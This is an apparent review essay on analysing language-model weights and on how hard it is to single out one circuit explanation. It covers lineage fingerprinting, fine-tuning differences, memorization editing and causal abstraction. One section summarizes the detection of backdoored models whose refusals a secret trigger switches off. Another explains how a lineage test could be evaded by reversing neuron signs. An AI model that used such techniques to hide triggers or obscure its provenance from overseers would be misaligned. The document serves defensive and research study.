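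A simple comparison of output probabilities did worse. Code Llama was derived from Llama 2, but its predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied a better output test, by Nikolic and colleagues, to 176 models. The test identified 146 of 160 derived pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Ancestry can therefore often be detected from outputs too, but the function a model computes can't determine its ancestry, because two independent training runs could in principle produce the same function.

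### Tests that withstand rewritten weights

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons after fine-tuning, which defeats both tests without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a version that doesn't depend on the neurons' order. In Llama models, each neuron multiplies two quantities, and reordering the neurons moves both together. The researcher pairs up the two models' neurons twice, once by each quantity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version compares activations, so it requires running both models on text, but any ordinary text will do.

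The resulting score behaved like a p-value, though it isn't provably an exact one. The scores of 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those of related pairs were below $10^{-307}$. The test still worked after the researchers replaced a feed-forward block with one twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate it. They also trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four stages, which gave scores of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would be a false alarm at a threshold of 0.05, but four independent readings would include one this low about 10% of the time.

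Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every change that preserves the outputs. Someone could apparently evade the test, as they describe it, by reversing the sign of the second quantity in every neuron and reversing the output weights to compensate. The cosine between matching neurons would then be near −1 instead of 1, so the second pairing would miss the correct matches. Ignoring the signs of the cosines should fix this.

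Several tests from 2026 need no text. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use a score that stayed the same in their experiments when the weights were changed in ways that preserve the model's function. On two sets of small models, it ranked every modified copy above every independent model and every model that had only learned to imitate the original's outputs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the singular values of one matrix per layer. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these values.

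Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 published models with eight possible parents. Their method identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and flagged none of the 107 false ones, a result still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. It can also estimate each parent's proportion in a merged model, which developers make by averaging the weights of several others. The method samples every model's weights at the same positions, so a merged model's sample is approximately the same weighted average of its parents' samples. In one case, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the published values.

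When two models are related, Zhu and colleagues' tests can't determine whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third.

### What fine-tuning changed

If the original model is public, an observer can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference for each matrix into directions, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

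For an activation $a$, the tuned matrix adds $\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$ to the original output. If $\Delta W$ has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it changes the output for the activation $(1, 1)$ by $(3, 0.1)$, almost entirely along the first direction. Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the few directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added.

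They tested this on models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They took the 20 largest output directions of two matrices in each layer and recorded the range of cosines between these directions and the activations in ordinary conversations. They then flagged any conversation whose cosines fell outside that range. In eight of nine set-ups, this flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations.

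In one of these models, a standard analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from other prompts when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained 10. One of the directions from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly, and computing that direction required no prompts.

The method also detected questions about topics that developers had trained models to forget, but less consistently. It flagged 91% and 95% of the responses for two such models and only 36% for a third.

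Researchers have to run the model to find out what a direction stands for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public chat models and had another language model summarize the conversations at the two extremes of each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 of the summaries for Qwen 2.5, one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. When given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most often, but it put the other two in the wrong order.

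OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so the researchers could check the summaries against them. Three directions matched requests for the image generator Midjourney, though these made up only about 0.1% of the examples sampled. No direction matched political content, which made up 2% to 4%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. If so, the directions reflect what training changed, and the absence of a direction for a topic is only weak evidence that the data lacked that topic.

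The subtraction also requires both models to use the same coordinates. Ordinary fine-tuning preserves them, but if someone reorders the neurons afterwards, $\Delta W$ contains large differences that training didn't cause.

### Memorized text and the curvature of the loss

Researchers who have no earlier version of a model to subtract can measure how much each part of the weights matters for predicting text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) measures this by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in some direction.

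Earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can stop a model from reciting a passage exactly. But each passage depends on different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized text and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected to find memorization in the directions with low average curvature.

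For a weight matrix $W$, they estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. Let $v_j$ be the main directions of the activations that enter the matrix, with mean squared size $\mu_j$, and let $u_i$ be the main directions of the gradients at its output, with mean squared size $\lambda_i$. The matrix can then be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

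They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they did this to two matrices in each of three layers. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. After the edit, the model completed 16.1% of memorized historical quotations, compared with 60% after an earlier method that learns from examples of what to remove. Ordinary prediction became somewhat worse. Perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

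The edit affected other abilities by different amounts. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt. It kept 74% to 86% on questions that required remembered facts, and its recall declined much more for rare facts than for common ones. On mathematics, it kept 66% to 74%. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

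The arithmetic results fit two explanations, and Merullo and colleagues don't choose between them. The model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them with directions that few other tasks use. Average curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it reflects how many texts use a direction and how strongly, but not what the direction does.

A simpler edit deleted the smallest singular directions of the weights, which it identified without using any text. It did about as well on this model, which still recited 3.0% of training passages and 17.5% of quotations, but it did worse than the curvature method on the quotations in a smaller model. For both edits, the researchers chose layers by testing which ones reduced recitation, so they needed to know some memorized passages. Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled, as gradients do, so a rescaled copy of the model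 could give a different ranking of components.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition aims to explain the computation itself by finding simple pieces that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test I know of, on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

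They write each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each part $u_c v_c^\top$ reads one direction of the incoming activation and writes one direction of the output, and $\Delta$ is a remainder. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network estimates, for each token position, an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part. The researchers then multiply each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and run the model. A part with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can be removed wholly or partly.

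Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates together. It penalizes five things:

- changes in the output when the $m_c$ are random
- changes in the output when a search picks the most damaging $m_c$
- high total importance
- parts that are important on many inputs
- a large remainder.

The search matters because two parts can cancel each other, as neurons can. A test that removed all the unimportant parts at once could discard both without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, including those that remove only one of the pair, so both parts have to count as important.

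The finished decomposition had 9,972 active parts, of which the model needed about 205 at each position. With only the important parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output held up only partly under the search, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but divergences this large mean that some combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts can still wreck the output.

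Many of the parts had recognizable roles. Parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head isn't always the natural unit of computation. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

Requiring the parts to add up to $W$ does not determine a unique decomposition. A layer that copies two numbers can be split into one part for each number, or into one part for their sum and one for their difference. If each input has only one nonzero number, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two, so the first scores better on the objective. If both numbers are almost always nonzero, either split needs both parts, and the two score equally. The result therefore depends on the text as well as the weights.

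The decomposition also depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some decompositions had merged two unrelated computations into one part. They added the penalty on frequent use to prevent this, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice. *Weights Read and Write Features*, a follow-up from September 2026, reports that the method's sparsity penalty is often too weak, which makes parts active on too many inputs, or too strong, which makes them active on too few. Bushnaq and colleagues do find that their method splits features into narrower ones less than sparse dictionaries do. This reduces one source of ambiguity, but it doesn't settle which of several equally sparse decompositions to choose.

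### Networks that read other networks' weights

Another approach is to train a second network to predict facts about a model from its weights. Equivalent weights should get the same prediction, so researchers often build the second network to ignore the order of the neurons.

Kozyra and Bronstein trained a model that takes other models' weights as input, using 1,200 image classifiers with 0.11 to 9.1 million weights. From the weights alone, it predicted each classifier's error on 20 groups of images, in clean, blurred and noisy versions. It correctly ranked about 90% of pairs of classifiers by average error for architectures it hadn't seen in training, and about 88% for architectures larger than any in its training set. It can also process GPT-2 models with up to 355 million weights, but that test used random weights and measured only memory use. It does not support rotary position encoding,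 which many current language models use.

*CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) predicts the weights of a smaller network that should imitate the original. In the best case, further training from these weights was typically about nine times faster than training from a pruned copy of the original, but the original network had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

Both methods are trained to predict what a network does, or how to build another that does the same. Their success is evidence that this information can be read from the weights, which isn't surprising, since the weights determine what the network does. Neither result shows the steps the network takes to compute its outputs.

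### What an observer needs besides the weights

Most of these methods require a reference model or some knowledge of the training data. Lineage tests require a second model for comparison, and computing weight differences requires the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models but did little better than guessing in others. If developers release only the final model and keep the data private, an observer may have neither a reference model nor knowledge of the training data. Results from cryptography also show limits on what any efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights.

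We also can't tell from a model's training how it produced a particular answer. A weight difference may show that fine-tuning emphasized mathematics, but a model with that training could add two numbers by combining angles or by looking up stored sums. Similarly, the failed sum of 220 shows that the correct answer depended on the deleted components, but not what they contributed. Bushnaq and colleagues come closer to describing the steps because they can trace how the important parts affect one another on a given input. However, they have to run the model on that input, and their model is about 1,700 times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

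## Whether a single circuit or algorithm can be singled out

A researcher who has a model's weights and can record and overwrite every activation still has to explain how the model uses them. In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation usually consists of an algorithm and the location of each step in the network. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the tests that researchers accept. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough for them to list the candidates.

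### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute XOR. They allowed only explanations built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and they searched in both orders that researchers use.

In the first search, the researchers looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. To interpret a circuit, they picked a boundary for each neuron, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a logic gate that matched the resulting values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

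In the second search, they started with an algorithm and used interventions to test which neurons could carry its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

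### One circuit with 24 interpretations

Méloux and colleagues list every interpretation of one circuit from another XOR network, so we can check how much these explanations really disagree. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, which I'll call $p$ and $q$, two in the second, $r$ and $s$, and the output. The published boundaries imply the following order of activations:

| Neuron | Lowest activation | Middle | Highest |
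|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | both inputs are 1 | one input is 1 | both inputs are 0 |
| $r$ | one input is 1 | both inputs are 0 | both inputs are 1 |
| $s$ | both inputs are 1 | both inputs are 0 | one input is 1 |

With a boundary at −0.003, $p$ is 0 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "not both". With a boundary at 0.321, it is 1 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "neither". The neuron $q$ can be read in the same two ways.

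In one interpretation, $p$ computes "not both", $q$ computes "neither", $r$ computes "if $p$ then $q$", and the output is the opposite of $r$, so $s$ plays no part. In another, $p$ computes "neither", $q$ computes "not both", $s$ computes "$q$ and not $p$", and the output copies $s$, so $r$ plays no part. Both interpretations give XOR and fit every recorded activation, but they differ in what $p$ and $q$ compute and in which neuron determines the output.

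Still, the disagreement is smaller than the number 24 suggests. The list contains only six different sets of boundaries, each in four versions that differ only in how some gate would respond to values that never occur together. For example, if $p$ means "not both" and $q$ means "neither", $p$ can't be 0 while $q$ is 1, so recordings can't show whether $s$ computes "$p$ or $q$" or just copies $p$.

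Requiring every variable to be 0 or 1 also creates some of the ambiguity. Each neuron separates three cases (neither input is 1, one is, or both are), and a single boundary has to merge two of them. A description with three-valued variables would cover all six sets of boundaries, but it wouldn't help to choose among this network's 59 working circuits.

### Testing an algorithm with interventions

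An intervention can create the missing combination. The researcher runs the network on the inputs (1, 1), where $p$ is 0, and replaces $q$'s activation with the one it has on (0, 0), where $q$ is 1. If $s$ computes "$p$ or $q$", its value should now be 1, and if it copies $p$, its value should be 0.

Causal abstraction turns comparisons like this into a formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, building on work by Beckers and Halpern. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. She then runs both on one input, but sets a chosen variable and its matching part to the values they would have on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

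Suppose the algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and returns 1 if both statements are true. On (1, 1), it returns 0 because the second statement is false. If we replace that value with the one from (0, 0), where the second statement is true, the algorithm returns 1. A network can pass this test only if the swap makes it return 1, even though the correct answer for both original inputs is 0.

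Méloux and colleagues used this test in their algorithm-first search and counted only perfect scores. In the network with the 24 interpretations, they tried 56 formulas for XOR. Four passed, in a total of 12 placements. Some of this variety is only a difference in wording. "At least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. But the first formula's "at least one" can be placed in either of two neurons, so the test doesn't identify which one carries that value.

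### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search learns the map by gradient descent but allows only rotations and reflections. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves the task.

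A case with four inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose that inputs 1 to 4 each produce a different activation in some hidden layer. We can choose a map that gives input 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), input 2 (2, 2), and so on, and assign the algorithm's variable to the first coordinate. This coordinate identifies the input, so it determines what the variable's value should be.

Suppose we now copy the first coordinate from input 2 into a run on input 3. This gives (2, 3), which no ordinary input produces, so we can choose which activation the map converts it back to. We choose one that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm would give if its variable came from input 2 and everything else from input 3. Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs gives a perfect score.

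The map in this construction is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some activation. A rival algorithm would also get a perfect score, with a different table.

The general proof repeats the construction layer by layer and needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
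- In every layer, each possible answer follows from some activation.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The third condition can fail when a language model's final layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be the most probable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. Their theorem covers interventions that insert values the model itself can produce, as most researchers' experiments do, but not stricter forms of the test that allow arbitrary values.

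### Whether activations preserve the input

The second condition, called injectivity, can fail. ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so a layer can permanently lose the difference between two inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights is almost surely injective, meaning that the probability that any two texts share the same activations in some layer is zero.

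Their proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, ignoring rounding. It compares a layer's activations at all token positions together, and they only conjecture that the last position is enough. The proof applies to transformers before training, but they looked for collisions in the small trained networks they studied and found none.

If a model is injective, every layer in principle retains all the information in the text. Some function can therefore recover any property of the text from any layer, whether or not the model uses that property. The information may also be unusable in practice, because two texts might produce activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place.

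### Perfect alignments with untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With nonlinear maps, the network's alignment with the expected algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, the alignment was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, and someone who used only linear maps might take this drop as evidence about where the network does the comparison. The most complex map reached more than 80% alignment even in untrained networks.

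They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case for circuit research. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights learn the task, but those with 31 and 70 million don't. Nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with all of them, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. These untrained models can't solve the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the map must have supplied the solution.

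The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't complex enough.

If only linear maps are allowed, the proof no longer works, because a rotation has too few adjustable numbers to store an arbitrary lookup table. Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the 410-million-weight model, where alignment improved over training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. But this restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. It would miss variables stored in other ways, such as the onion-like layers mentioned earlier. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the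 task than the model did, so the maps may themselves learn some of the solution. Nor does the restriction leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues used a stricter one, matching each variable to whole neurons, and still found many explanations.

Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the nonlinear alignment failed. This test is good at exposing maps that have memorized answers, because a lookup table has no entries for new names. But it may not single out one algorithm, since two different algorithms in a language model could both generalize. It also can't be used on a task like XOR, which has only four possible inputs and so leaves no new ones to test on.

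Makelov and colleagues described a subspace illusion, in which an intervention works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, replied that whether this counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also argued that the explanations their method finds still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of the method as a tool. But two explanations can both be useful for prediction and control, so usefulness is a weaker standard and doesn't show that only one explanation is right.

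### Different circuits for the same task in pretrained models

Nobody can list every circuit of a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and used a mixed set as a control. They extracted three circuits for each model and set of tokens, 75 in all. Their extraction method starts from the whole model and removes connections one at a time, beginning with those that matter least to the output.

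Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. These results are evidence against the model copying rare and common tokens in different ways, which the circuit diagrams alone might suggest. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the inputs determine which one.

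They checked that their tests could find a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They then removed components and confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of these models. Their method detected the difference in all six models they analysed. The main experiment could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also couldn't detect specialization within a component or at particular token positions.

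A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how it is tested. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes only one of these connections. Many studies would keep all 100 when they run the circuit. Keeping every connection raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections that aren't in it.

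### Treating equivalent explanations as one

If interchangeable circuits count as the same explanation, a researcher can report what they have in common and ignore their differences. This is reasonable for the copying task, where the shared connections produce nearly all of the behavior. It also eliminates some of the competing explanations in the XOR example, since formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 can be translated into each other and so count as one.

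It is difficult to decide when two explanations are equivalent. If they only have to give the same answers, all 45,543 interpretations of the first XOR network count as one, but then we learn only that the network computes XOR. If they must also have the same intermediate values in the same neurons, most of them stay separate. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics give the same predictions in terms of different quantities. Physicists use both and know exactly how to translate between them. For two circuits in a language model, researchers would first have to show that such a translation exists and choose how much detail it must preserve.

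### Seven choices an analyst has to make

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August, Mahale (2026) held the model and task fixed and varied the analysis to see whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts documenting the same system should give compatible accounts of it.

The model was GPT-2 Small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices, each with options taken from published software:

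- how to score the importance of connections
- how to switch a connection off
- what corrupted text to use for comparison
- how to measure whether the circuit works
- how strict a threshold to apply
- which wording of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to use.

One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software's standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse or widely distributed.

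Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but fixing it lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections.

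Circuit size explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 are unlikely to get the same description. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers dominate, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time. Statements about random circuits of the same sizes differed 38.2% of the time, so the method does find something about the model, but analysts who use it can contradict each other about where a behaviour takes place.

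Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but these agreed barely more often than unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time. Circuits whose answers are mostly guesses won't agree on much. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time, and two unrelated circuits of that accuracy would agree on about 90.5% of examples. For these accurate circuits, kappa mainly measures whether they fail on the same few examples, and they could fail on different ones while sharing the steps that produce the correct answers. A better test would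 be to replace activations from one setting with those from another, as Makou and colleagues did.

Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and kept the method the same, whereas Mahale changed the method. A model could copy rare and common tokens in the same way while some analyses describe its behaviour badly. Mahale's result covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M hadn't been run when the preprint appeared.

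### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

Researchers often support an explanation of a model's answer by changing a group of neurons and showing that the answer changes. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

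The experiment used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

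Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's output was less certain. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the logit of the correct answer was less than 4 above that of the intermediate one, but in only 4 of 13 cases where the gap was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and presents the pattern as exploratory.

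Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the gap by 1 and their effects add up, as they roughly did in the experiment. If the gap is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, and the 12 can be split into four separate sets of three. If the gap is 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The model could compute both answers in the same way. Overlap among confident answers is therefore not good evidence that the model has a unique circuit for them, especially as the search covered only 12 preselected neurons. Two separate sets that each change the answer could also be parts of one mechanism that adds up many small contributions.

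*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), cited by Yavuz, provides further evidence of alternatives in large models. It found several sparse circuits for the same task that differed in structure but all reproduced the model's behaviour. One was very sparse, and no single connection in it was indispensable.

### What counts as beating chance

Several of these results depend on a comparison with a null model, which is something that should contain no explanation. A method that finds an algorithm in a network with random weights would probably have found it anywhere, so the nonlinear alignments with untrained Pythia models fail this comparison. However, untrained networks aren't always good null models. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these networks do compute the gate even though nobody trained them to.

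The result can depend on the choice of null model. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons matter to the answer. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model relied on that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

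Comparison with a null model can therefore rule out explanations that a method would produce from almost anything, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both do better than chance, as with the rival accounts of $p$ and $q$ in the XOR circuit.

A later paper by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, takes the statistical approach further by treating a circuit as an estimate with a margin of error and analysing how much discovered circuits vary. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Mahale proposes that anyone who files a circuit-based claim should list the defensible ways to do the analysis and report what share of them support the claim.

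These procedures improve on an arbitrary choice of one circuit by measuring a spread, but the spread depends on which analyses are included. Mahale divided the planned analyses equally among four measures of success. The thresholds then eliminated most circuits for three of the measures and almost none for the fourth, which supplied 52% of the results. A different but equally defensible set of thresholds could have changed which statement was most common. And if a method is consistently biased towards one kind of circuit, repeating it will give a stable answer that may still be wrong.
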